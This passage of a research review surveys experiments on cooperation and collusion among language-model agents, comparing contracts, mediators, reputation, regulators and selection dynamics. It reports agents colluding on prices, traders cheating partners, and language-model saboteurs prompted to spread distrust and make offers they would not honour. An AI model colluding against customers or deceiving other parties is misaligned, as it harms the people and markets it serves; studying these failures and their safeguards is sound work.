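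The authority in *Institutional AI* was active from the first round, so the paper mainly tested whether enforcement can prevent collusion from becoming established. Cahyono's results suggest that breaking up an established group could be harder, though checking code and dividing a market are very different tasks.

### Five kinds of measures from human markets

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the measures people use against collusion into five groups and suggests a version of each for AI agents.

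| Measure | Example among people | Version for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 | Lower rewards, remove tools or exclude an agent |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | The truck maker MAN revealed that cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion | Give immunity to the first agent that reports the others |
| Monitoring and auditing | Regulators screen bids in electricity markets | Log messages and actions, and audit at random |
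| Market design | Sealed bids make it harder to spot and punish a cartel member that cheats | Hide rivals' prices, limit messages or bring in new agents |
| Governance | Independent monitors attend meetings about construction bids | Separate the overseers from the operators, and let people shut agents down |

The proposals are mostly untested. Idowu and colleagues, for example, recommend combining different models, but the evidence for this is mixed. Prices stayed near the competitive level when Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a much simpler learning program, but pairing a large language model with a smaller one hardly lowered prices. In *Institutional AI*, the pair that reached the highest collusion tier without governance consisted of two different models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini.

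Leniency creates a social dilemma among the colluders. They would all be better off if nobody talked, but each gains by reporting first. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee (2023) that applies this idea to pricing. An authority promises to make up the lost revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but only if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. Sellers then no longer need to fear a price war, so each has a reason to cut first. If the proposal works as intended, prices return to the competitive level and the authority never has to pay.

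The measures can also interfere with one another. Limiting communication makes it harder to plan a cartel, but it may also stop an agent from reporting one. A reward for reporting can backfire too, if agents take turns colluding and confessing.

### Attribution, identity and useful cooperation

Before an authority can punish collusion, it has to decide who is responsible. Investigators of a human cartel may find emails or minutes of meetings. When AI agents learn to collude from experience, perhaps without anyone telling them to, the cause might lie in the original model, later training, the owner's prompt or the design of the market. Idowu and colleagues call this the attribution problem. Fining owners regardless of intention would at least give them a reason to check their agents, but it could punish a company for behaviour it did not design and could not easily have foreseen.

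Penalties, like bad reputations, also lose their force if an agent can return under a new identity. Penalizing the agent's owner avoids part of this problem, but an authority that bans a model still has to decide whether the ban covers a slightly altered version. Nobody has settled how different a model must be to count as a new one.

The hardest problem may be telling harmful cooperation from useful cooperation. Agents built on the same model can behave alike without coordinating, and in a new kind of market it may be unclear what normal competition looks like. Penalties that are too broad could also deter agents from cooperating when everyone would benefit.

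Sivachandran and Paleja's remedy for cartels, called CURB, illustrates this. CURB changes an agent's training by subtracting a penalty for retaliation from its reward:

training reward = profit − λD

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, and D measures how differently the agent acts after a rival defects than after it cooperates. D is 0 for an agent that ignores what its rival did and 1 for an agent that never takes the same action after a defection as after cooperation. Sivachandran and Paleja proved that in two-player games, under certain assumptions about learning, a strong enough penalty prevents agents from settling into collusion based on threats. In simulated markets, CURB also greatly reduced collusion among simple learning agents.

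But tit-for-tat has a D of 1. An agent trained with CURB would learn not to punish a shop that lowers its prices, which is good for customers. If the same agent shared a lake with others, it would also learn not to respond to overfishing.

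## Two experiments that compare the mechanisms

Ranking the mechanisms across separate experiments is hard because the models, games and instructions differ. Two studies from 2026 tested several mechanisms side by side. Tewolde and colleagues had language models play four small games and found that contracts worked best, followed by mediators. Ng and Shen ran a simulated market and gradually added saboteurs. Mediation did best there, but traders who could sign contracts earned slightly less than traders who could only talk.

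### Four games and six models

Two of the four games are the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game, with the same payoffs as before. The other two require more steps of reasoning.

In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put more money into a business, and at the same time the business owner decides whether to share the returns. If the investor invests and the owner shares, each gets 10. If the investor invests and the owner keeps the returns, the owner gets 20 and the investor gets 0. If the investor holds back and the owner shares, the investor gets 6 and the owner gets 2. If the investor holds back and the owner keeps the returns, each gets 4. The owner earns more by keeping the returns whatever the investor does, so an investor who realises this holds back, and each gets 4.

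In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If they name the same price, each earns that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2. If both name 5, each earns 5, but a seller who names 4 against 5 earns 6. Likewise, 3 is the best reply to 4, and 2 is the best reply to 3, so sellers who think this through both name 2.

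Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own total points, and labelled the moves A0, A1 and so on, so that the models had to work out the game from its payoffs. Every combination of models played each game three times, except under reputation, where partners kept changing. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

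In the repeated games, the prompt gave an 80% chance of another round, and agents could see the last three rounds. In the reputation games, agents met a new partner each round. A simple record showed what happened in the partner's recent matches, and a fuller record also showed what the agents in those matches had done before. For mediation and contracts, each agent first proposed a design. The agents then voted for as many proposals as they liked, and the one with the most votes won. Agents could still refuse to delegate to the mediator, and a contract took effect only if everyone signed it.

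### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all these mechanisms can support cooperation. If an outcome is better for every player than some equilibrium of the original game, a mediator or a contract can give the players that outcome's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which nobody relies on empty threats. Repetition and the fuller reputation record can do the same if the continuation probability is high enough.

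In the proof, players punish defection by returning permanently to the original equilibrium. A mediator's plan can include the same threat. A contract can instead make each player pay a large sum to every player who cooperates. If all players cooperate, the payments cancel out.

The guarantee is weaker for the simple record, which doesn't distinguish punishing from cheating. The proof for that record covers only Nash equilibrium, which allows threats that nobody would want to carry out. The proof is also limited to Nash equilibrium when agents can see only a few past rounds, as in the experiment.

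Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one mechanism to work better than another. Any difference in the results must therefore come from how the models play.

### Results in each game

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average |
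|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, simple record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, nearly all the models defected nearly all the time. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest of them, which cooperated about half the time in most games.

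Contracts' lead over mediation comes almost entirely from the public goods game. In the other three games, contracts average 0.78 and mediation 0.77. Mediation is harder with three players because a plan to contribute only when all three delegate fails whenever one of them doesn't delegate, and GPT-4o and Qwen often didn't.

In the trust game, the two players earn 20 in total whenever the investor invests, whether the owner shares the returns or keeps them all. A high average score therefore shows that investors took the risk, but it doesn't show that owners treated them fairly.

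Contracts move points between players, so an average can also hide an unequal split. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 points while Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have got if nobody had contributed. Both averages varied a lot across the three repeats. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games.

### Why reputation did so badly

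An agent gains from a good reputation only if others treat it better because of it. Tewolde and colleagues found that the models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no history. They did punish bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against agents that had just defected. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, all the models except Gemini defected in at least half of their first rounds, so many agents had a bad record from the start.

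The models cooperated less with the fuller record than with the simple one. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simple record, the average score also fell from 0.54 to 0.32 as the continuation probability rose from 0.7 to 0.9, even though a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable.

These results apply to raw histories, which each agent had to interpret for itself. Tewolde and colleagues did not test systems that label each agent "good" or "bad" under a fixed rule such as stern judging. Those systems might be easier for models to use.

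### Proposals for mediators and contracts

The agents had to design their own mediators and contracts, so they could fail by designing them badly. For example, a mediator in the prisoner's dilemma might cooperate even when only one agent delegates to it. The other agent could then defect and earn 3 instead of the 2 it would get by delegating too, so mutual delegation would not be an equilibrium.

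In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games, mainly because of poor designs from GPT-4o, Qwen and GPT-5.2.

Each contract set an amount that an agent would receive from the others, or pay to them, for each move. In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract that pays an agent *a* for cooperating and charges it *b* for defecting makes cooperation the better choice if *a* + *b* is more than the 1 point gained by defecting. This condition is easy to meet because the agents could make the payments as large as they liked. One contract in Tewolde and colleagues' appendix pays an agent 18 points for one move and charges it 3 for the other. About 81% of the contracts for the prisoner's dilemma and 94% of those for the public goods game made cooperation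 at least as good as defection whatever the others did. The trust game was harder, and most models succeeded only 50% to 67% of the time.

The vote made up for many of the bad proposals, since a group needs only one good design. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and all the agents then signed the winning contract even more often.

### When users switch to better models

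Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users who kept switching to the models that earned more, starting with equal shares of the six models and running a thousand steps of replicator dynamics. Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02, because GPT-4o cooperated more than the others and lost its users. The average instead rose to 0.99 with repetition and to 1.00 with either mediation or contracts.

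A simple model shows why the direction changes. Suppose every agent in the game with the caps either delegates to the mediator or defects on its own. If x is the share that delegates, a delegator earns 2 with probability x and 1 otherwise, which comes to 1 + x. A defector always earns 1. The population average is 1 + x², so the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x (1 + x − 1 − x²) = x² (1 − x)

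This is positive in every mixed population, whereas the one-shot dilemma gave −x (1 − x), which is always negative. Delegation takes 103 units of time to grow from 1% to 50%, because delegators rarely meet one another at first and gain little from delegating. It then grows from 50% to 99% in 5.6 units.

The six models started from a favourable position. In the mixed population with mediation, GPT-4o scored 0.24 and Qwen 0.58, while the other four scored between 0.76 and 0.87. Once users left the two weakest models, almost everyone delegated, so the mixed-population average of 0.70 mostly reflects how many weak models the researchers included.

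Selection can also remove models that do well at first. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen had the second-highest payoff in the initial population and the second-lowest in the final one. An agent that profits from other agents' mistakes stops profiting once users abandon the agents that make those mistakes.

This test could not cover reputation, because the calculation needs a fixed table of what each model earns against every other model. Under reputation, what Claude earns against Qwen depends on what both did with earlier partners, so it changes with the rest of the population. Researchers could instead replay the whole game each time the models' shares of the population changed, but this would take far more runs.

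### A market with saboteurs

Ng and Shen studied 18 traders, all running on DeepSeek-V3, in a market with three goods. Each trader can make only one good. It loses 1 point for each unit it makes and gains 3 points for each unit it consumes of the other two goods. If two traders swap one unit each, both gain 2 points overall. But a trader can also take the other's goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen prompted the traders to care only about their own point totals.

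The traders could exchange messages, deal with seven to nine neighbours, and remember how each partner had treated them. One condition gave them only these abilities, and each of the other seven added one mechanism.

After round 50, Ng and Shen added four saboteurs, simple programs that always cheated. They added four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150, so saboteurs made up 47% of the market at the end. The table shows the sum of the honest traders' average points from each round.

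| Condition | Rounds 1–50, no saboteurs | Rounds 151–200, 16 saboteurs | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Choosing trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

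Traders used the mediator for 58% of their trades. When both sides delegated, the mediator carried out the exchange and neither could cheat.

The regulator is adapted from the governance graph in *Institutional AI*. It penalized traders that cheated in more than 40% of their recent trades, cheated the same partner at least three times in five rounds, or produced or traded too little. The penalties began with a warning, rose through fines of 2, 4 and 6 points, and ended with a three-round suspension. Earnings were more equal under the regulator than in any other condition, but the average was 17% lower than with mediation.

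### Why punishment left traders worse off

With costly sanctions, a trader could give up 1 point to take 3 from somebody else. With complaints, a trader paid 1 point to bring a case. If it won, it received 3 points and the cheat paid 5, but if the complaint was false, it paid another 2. A trader that expects to win with probability p therefore gains on average if

3p − 1 − 2(1 − p) > 0

which means p has to be above 60%.

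Ng and Shen attribute the poor results to traders leaving the sanctioning to others and to fees that discouraged complaints. But this doesn't explain why both groups did so much worse than traders who could only talk. If traders had ignored the sanctions, they should have earned about 318 points in the first 50 rounds, but they earned 189. Each point spent on sanctions destroys 4 points in total, so the traders would have had to spend nearly 12 points per round between them to account for the whole gap. Perhaps they punished one another heavily, or perhaps the threat of punishment made them trade less.

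In another simulation, prevention also worked better than punishment. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town whose ten agents could steal, hit one another and burn down buildings. When the system blocked these actions, there were, as expected, no crimes. When it allowed them and punished the offender, the offender typically committed another crime within about an hour of simulated time. The researchers had designed the system they were testing, and most of the crimes came from a single agent instructed to create conflict, which made it unusually hard to deter.

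### The strongest attack on the mediator

Ng and Shen then replaced the simple saboteurs with language models whose only goal was to harm the honest traders, and improved the models' instructions over six versions. The most damaging version spread distrust between honest traders and made offers it did not intend to honour. The honest traders' total fell from 1,556 to 1,350, a loss of 13.3%. In rounds 51 to 100, they traded with one another 28.5% less.

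They call the mediator robust because honest traders still gained from taking part. This is an easy standard to meet, since traders gained under all eight conditions, including costly sanctions, when the simple saboteurs were present. Their definition of robustness also requires a comparison with a market that has no mechanism and faces the same attack, but they attacked only the market with the mediator. The experiment therefore shows that these saboteurs could not ruin that market, but not that another mechanism would have done worse against them.

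### Why contracts did well in one study and badly in the other

The two studies used the word "contract" for quite different arrangements.

| | Tewolde and colleagues | Ng and Shen |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the mechanism** | nearly everyone defects | traders know their partners and often cooperate |
| **What a contract covers** | the whole game | one trade between two agents |
| **Who sets the payment** | the agents | fixed at 6 points per breach |
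| **Delay** | does not matter | goods spoil |

The first difference is probably the most important. Agents in the one-shot games defected without contracts, whereas the traders already had reasons to be honest because they dealt with the same neighbours repeatedly. Contracts therefore had less to add among the traders.

Tewolde and colleagues tested a similar case, Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even without a mechanism. Contracts were the least effective mechanism. Agents averaged 4.3 points out of 5 with contracts, 3.7 with no mechanism, 4.8 with repetition and 5.0 with the simple reputation record. GPT-4o and Qwen still failed to coordinate when they had contracts, perhaps because contracts complicated the game.

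The market results also support this explanation. Before there were any saboteurs, traders who could sign contracts earned 271 points, while traders who could only talk earned 318. As saboteurs arrived, earnings rose to 287 for traders with contracts and fell to 283 for those who could only talk. Contracts seem to have protected traders but also to have lowered their earnings, so that they were worth using only when saboteurs were common.

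Most of that loss came from reduced trade. Traders completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk. Ng and Shen point out that traders rejected 723 of the 4,817 proposed contracts and let another 725 expire. Of the 3,330 contracts that came due, traders breached 708, or 21%. The larger problem was how few contracts they proposed. Even if they had signed and honoured every one, they would have made fewer than half as many trades as the group that could only talk.

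Delay probably contributed, because a contract needed a proposal, a signature and then delivery, while goods lost a fifth of their quantity every round. The simulation rounded down, so a trader with one unit left over lost all of it.

Traders could still trade without a contract, but they seem to have nearly stopped. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a game where two players cross a board and need each other's coloured chips. The agents accepted 86% of the contracts they negotiated. When the game carried out the terms automatically, the players' joint reward rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. But contracts in ordinary language, which another model had to interpret, could leave players worse off. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 46% of the time with these contracts,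 61% with no contract and 79% with automatic terms. The contracts usually covered too few squares, and agents often cited them as a reason not to trade further.

The size of the penalty may also have mattered. A trader that breaches a contract keeps the goods it owed and could swap each unit elsewhere for something worth 3 points. The fixed penalty of 6 points therefore cancels the gain from withholding two units, but a trader that withholds four could still make a net gain of 6 points. A penalty of more than 3 points per unit would make breaches unprofitable, though no penalty would deter saboteurs that always cheat.

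Breaches did not necessarily hurt the victims much. If a trader hands over one unit and its partner breaches, the trader loses the 1 point it spent on production but collects 6, for a net gain of 5 points, compared with 2 from an honest swap. Breaches may have done more damage by making traders reluctant to sign again.

Traders with contracts made about a fifth as many trades as those who could only talk but earned 93% as much, so their trades were presumably larger. Traders with a mediator earned the most, though they also made fewer trades than those who could only talk (8,330).

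### How much weight the rankings can bear

The most serious weakness of Ng and Shen's study is that they ran each condition only once. Results can vary widely between runs with the same rules. In the simulated town, Hyland-Wood and colleagues counted between 0 and 33 crimes per run in three runs under one set of rules, and between 2 and 123 in five runs under another.

In the market study, the first version of the language-model saboteurs appeared to help the honest traders, who earned 14% more than they had with the simple saboteurs. Ng and Shen suggest that these saboteurs gave the others more opportunities to trade, but the increase could also be due to chance. If chance can move the total by 14%, the 13.3% loss from the strongest attack and the 7% gap between contracts and communication alone are uncertain too. Mediation's 29% lead over communication is more convincing, particularly because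 mediation was ahead in every 50-round period.

The prompts may have favoured mediation. They described delegation to traders as "your strongest tool against defection" and included an example of a mediator that already had a sensible plan. The mediator was also free to use and always honest. In one test by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, the organisation running the central system cheated, and the system let through 71 crimes by that organisation's own agents.

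All the traders ran on one model, and another model might have produced a different ranking. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) compared three ways for agents to commit, using seven models and five runs for each combination. In a simulated bank run, depositors could promise the bank they would stay in exchange for payment, make the same promise without payment, or form a coalition with each other. The bank survived in 23% of runs without any of these and in 74% with coalitions. But in a similar problem where lenders decide whether to renew a loan, unpaid agreements with the borrower did better on average than coalitions of lenders. Paid promises never came first, partly because the payments added to what the bank or borrower owed.

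Results also varied greatly by model. With DeepSeek agents, the bank survived every run even without a mechanism. With Claude agents, it failed in every run without a mechanism and survived every run with a coalition. With agents running on one of the GPT models, it failed in every run either way.

Tewolde and colleagues used six models and many more games, so their averages are more reliable. Their main limitation is that the models never changed, so selection could not produce one that had learned to write a misleading contract or exploit a flawed mediator. They leave agents built or trained for these games to future work. A score of 1.00 after selection therefore means that none of the other models could profitably displace the cooperative ones, which is a much easier test than facing an opponent trained to beat them.

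## Whether cooperation survives when the most successful agents are copied

Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching among six fixed models, and cooperation became almost complete when interactions were repeated or when mediation or contracts were available. In practice, people can also copy and alter a successful agent's prompt or strategy, and new kinds of agent can appear at any time. Cooperation then has to spread from a few agents to many and, once it is common, survive the arrival of new ones.

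### How many tit-for-tat players cooperation needs

Suppose users choose between two programs for the repeated game with the caps, with a continuation probability δ of 0.8. One program plays tit-for-tat and the other always defects. The table shows the expected total payoff over a match for the program on the left.

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 10 | 4 |
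| **Constant defector** | 7 | 5 |

The totals of 10 and 7 are the same as with permanent retaliation. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4.

If a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat and agents meet at random, tit-for-tat earns 10x + 4(1 − x) = 4 + 6x, and constant defection earns 7x + 5(1 − x) = 5 + 2x. Tit-for-tat earns more if x is above 25%. At 30% it earns 5.8 against the defectors' 5.6, and under the replicator dynamics it spreads until the defectors are gone. At 20% it earns 5.2 against 5.4 and dies out.

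For other values of δ, the threshold is (1 − δ)/δ, which is also the formula for the confidence an agent needs before it cooperates with a stranger.

A few tit-for-tat players can spread even if they start below the threshold, provided they meet each other often enough. Among defectors, who earn 5, a rare tit-for-tat player earns 4 + 6r, where r is the share of its matches that are against other tit-for-tat players, so it earns more than the defectors if r is above one sixth. A company could therefore start cooperation in a market of defectors with a few agents that do enough of their business with one another.

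### How defectors can return

Once the defectors are gone, a program that always cooperates earns 10, the same as tit-for-tat. Users who compare earnings have no reason to prefer either, so the share of unconditional cooperators can drift upwards by chance.

A constant defector earns 15 against an unconditional cooperator and 7 against tit-for-tat. If unconditional cooperators make up more than 37.5% of the population, a lone defector averages more than 10 and begins to spread.

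What happens next depends on how many tit-for-tat players are left. If they make up half the population, the replicator dynamics predict that the defectors will grow to nearly 8% and then disappear. Defectors hurt unconditional cooperators the most, so tit-for-tat ends up with 77% of the population. But if tit-for-tat's share is below 25% when the first defectors arrive, the defectors take over completely.

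Occasional defectors can therefore protect cooperation, because they reduce the number of agents that would never retaliate. A long period without any defectors is more dangerous, so a designer could regularly send in a few test agents that defect.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) point out in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* that reputation systems based on image scoring have the same weakness.

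### Switching among fixed models

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, ran tournaments between language models and classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. The main tournaments started with 24 agents, two copies each of two language models and ten classic strategies. Under Axelrod's payoffs, agents earned 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 5 for defecting against a cooperator. After each phase, the types that had earned more per move received more copies. The table shows how the newer pair of models did over five phases.

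| Continuation probability | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | Copies of GPT-4o mini | Copies of Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 88% | 85% | 2 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| 0.75 | 87% | 77% | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| 0.25 | 96% | 2% | 2 → 0 | 2 → 16 |

With these payoffs, permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation only if the continuation probability is at least 0.5. When it was 0.25, Gemini defected almost every time and took over most of the population, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and died out. The only other survivor was a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting.

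At 0.75, no type gained or lost a copy. This is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because Payne and Alloui-Cros rounded the population to whole agents and ran each tournament only once. With the rounding, a type with two copies had to earn about 12% more than average to gain a third copy, so smaller advantages had no effect.

Whom users compare themselves with can matter as much as how long relationships last. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends up below 120, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always contributed 2 per round, its fair share. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the last.

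With one such Qwen agent and five Gemini agents, the pool reaches 118. If p is 0.9, Qwen has a 10% chance of keeping 22 units, so it keeps 2.2 on average, while each Gemini agent averages 2. Qwen does best in this group, although six Gemini agents would have kept 20 units each.

Huynh and colleagues measured what five models earned in mixed groups, then simulated users who tended to copy agents with higher payoffs. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen. At p = 0.9, groups picked by selection reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when the model was picked at random. When thirty agents mixed across groups, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because users could see that agents in successful groups earned far more. Gemini already had the advantage in populations of seven or eight. The winner sometimes changed when they left out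 a model or weakened selection, so the effect of comparing across groups is of more general interest than Gemini's win.

### Strategies that change as agents copy them

Vallinder and Hughes let agents adapt the strategies they copied. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, started with 10 units each. In every round, half of them could give any part of their units to a partner, who received twice as much. No pair met more than once, but donors could see how much their partner had given in the previous round and some of what had happened before that. After twelve rounds, the richest six stayed. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own modified versions of the strategies. This continued for ten generations.

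Agents running on Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little over the generations, and GPT-4o agents gave less and less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous, but in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away between 50% and 54% of its units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation needs a minimum of initial generosity, much as tit-for-tat needs a minimum share of the population, but five runs are too few to establish this.

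It is also unclear how much of the change came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less so. Generosity could therefore have risen or fallen even if the survivors had been chosen at random.

### A market with a condition without selection

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested for this kind of bias by adding a condition without selection. Their experiment measured arithmetic instead of cooperation. Twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given before each task. In one market, agents paid a fine for every wrong answer. In another, there was no fine, but agents paid for every token, or short piece of text, they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced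 by a new one whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable agents. In the condition without selection, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and copied the prompts of randomly chosen agents.

| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, round 25 | Tokens, first round | Tokens, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fines for wrong answers** | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
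| **Charges for tokens** | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| **No selection** | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Without selection, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points, about half as much as in the market with fines. This rise was not statistically significant over ten runs and could be due to chance, but it shows how easily a study without this condition could mistake the effects of rewriting for those of selection.

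Accuracy fell in the market that charged for tokens because agents that wrote less also tended to make more mistakes, not because the market rewarded wrong answers. The agents had no information about how the market paid and received no feedback, so they could not have planned the change. Selection for low token use might similarly weaken cooperation by removing agents that use tokens to check a partner's record, though Pilgrim and colleagues did not test this.

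Another experiment applied selection to prompts in a social dilemma. According to Huynh and colleagues, Celiktemel and colleagues (2026) found that the prompts came to produce defection when selection acted on individuals but continued to produce cooperation when it acted on groups.

### Strategies that models write as programs

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) introduced a method in which a model writes complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and turns them into programs. The model writes each strategy with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Agents pass on their attitude when others copy them, and draw a new strategy with that attitude for each match. Copying continues until the whole population has the same attitude.

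Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A follow-up, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), tested four Chinese models. Both used populations of 12 agents, three ways of prompting each model and 500 runs for each combination. The table shows the range, across combinations, of how often aggressive agents took over. If attitude made no difference, they would take over in proportion to their starting share.

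| Starting share of aggressive agents | Moves that go wrong | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | none | 2–27% | 1–23% |
| 33% | 10% | 14–40% | 25–44% |
| 67% | none | 12–65% | 17–70% |
| 67% | 10% | 52–77% | 55–80% |

When agents made no mistakes, aggressive ones nearly always did worse than expected from their starting share. But matches lasted 1,000 rounds, which strongly favours strategies that cooperate until a partner defects. Under the payoffs in these studies, tit-for-tat agents would need to make up only about 0.05% of a large population to spread among constant defectors.

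Mistakes take away much of this advantage by setting off cycles of retaliation. Over a long match, they lower the average payoff of two tit-for-tat players from 3 points per round to 2.25.

Asking a model to criticise and improve its own strategies could also help aggressive agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the average payoff of aggressive strategies from 61% to 91% of what cooperative strategies earned. Aggressive agents that started with a two-thirds majority took over in 59% of runs, compared with 12% without this step.

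The number of wins for the cooperative attitude is less reliable than the results for the aggressive one, because cooperative and neutral strategies often behaved almost identically. With equal starting shares and no mistakes, cooperation was the most common outcome in 6 of the 12 combinations of Chinese models and prompts. When Zúñiga Bolívar had a different model convert a tenth of the strategies into code, the count rose to 9, but the aggressive results barely changed.

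### Groups of four and sixty-four

Cooperation fared much worse under selection in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which simulated 512 users. Each user chose a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to be selfish or collective. The models had written their strategies in advance as programs. Users played in random groups of 4 or 64, for twenty rounds at a time. They tended to copy the model and instruction of users with higher payoffs, and occasionally one switched at random.

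The three games were a public goods game, a game with a shared resource that could run out, and a collective-risk game in which everyone benefited if at least half the group contributed. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare is the players' total payoff, scaled from 0% (the lowest possible) to 100% (the highest possible).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
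|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think small groups did better because some consist entirely of collective agents. If half of all users choose the collective instruction, about 6% of groups of four will have only collective agents. These groups do well, and others copy their members. In a group of 64, the chance that every agent is collective is one in 18 quintillion, so almost every collective agent is grouped with selfish agents that earn more than it does.

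The public goods game also gave players less incentive to contribute in the larger groups. Each contribution was doubled and then split equally among the group, so a player who contributed one unit got back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. The experiment does not show how much of the decline came from this weaker incentive and how much from the mixing of users.

The instructions did not fully determine how well agents did. Groups of only selfish Gemini agents still did fairly well in the public goods game, whereas selfish GPT agents earned close to the minimum. Instructions can even have the opposite of the intended effect. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by the same number, which in theory affects only how fast the replicator dynamics run.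 But when no payoff was larger than 1, all five models they tested cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told they were cooperative. Selection that favours "selfish" agents at one payoff scale could therefore produce quite different behaviour at another.

### Why the results for pairs and large groups conflict

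The conflict is clearest in the results for GPT-5.4 Mini. In Zúñiga Bolívar's two-player game, its aggressive strategies took over in only 2% of runs with equal starting shares, no mistakes and the standard prompt. But in Willis and colleagues' groups of 64, GPT-5.4 Mini with selfish instructions ended up with 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game.

Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that the selection method or population size might explain the difference. Population size is unlikely to be the reason, because Willis and colleagues had 512 users in both conditions, and cooperation did much better when those users played in groups of four. Huynh and colleagues found that a larger population could even help cooperation if the groups stayed small.

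The players' ability to retaliate is a more plausible explanation. When an aggressive GPT strategy met a cooperative one in the two-player game, it earned only about 1.1 points per round because its partner soon stopped cooperating. Two cooperative strategies earned 3 points each. In Willis and colleagues' games, players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they could not tell who had defected, and if they stopped cooperating in response, they hurt everybody. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly by running both games under the same method of selection.

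*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) comes closest, because it used the same types of agent in pairs and in groups. All the agents ran on Gemma-3-12B. Neutral agents tried to earn as much as they could, benevolent agents were told not to exploit others, and deceptive agents were told to mislead them. In the two-player game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one move in ten went wrong at random.

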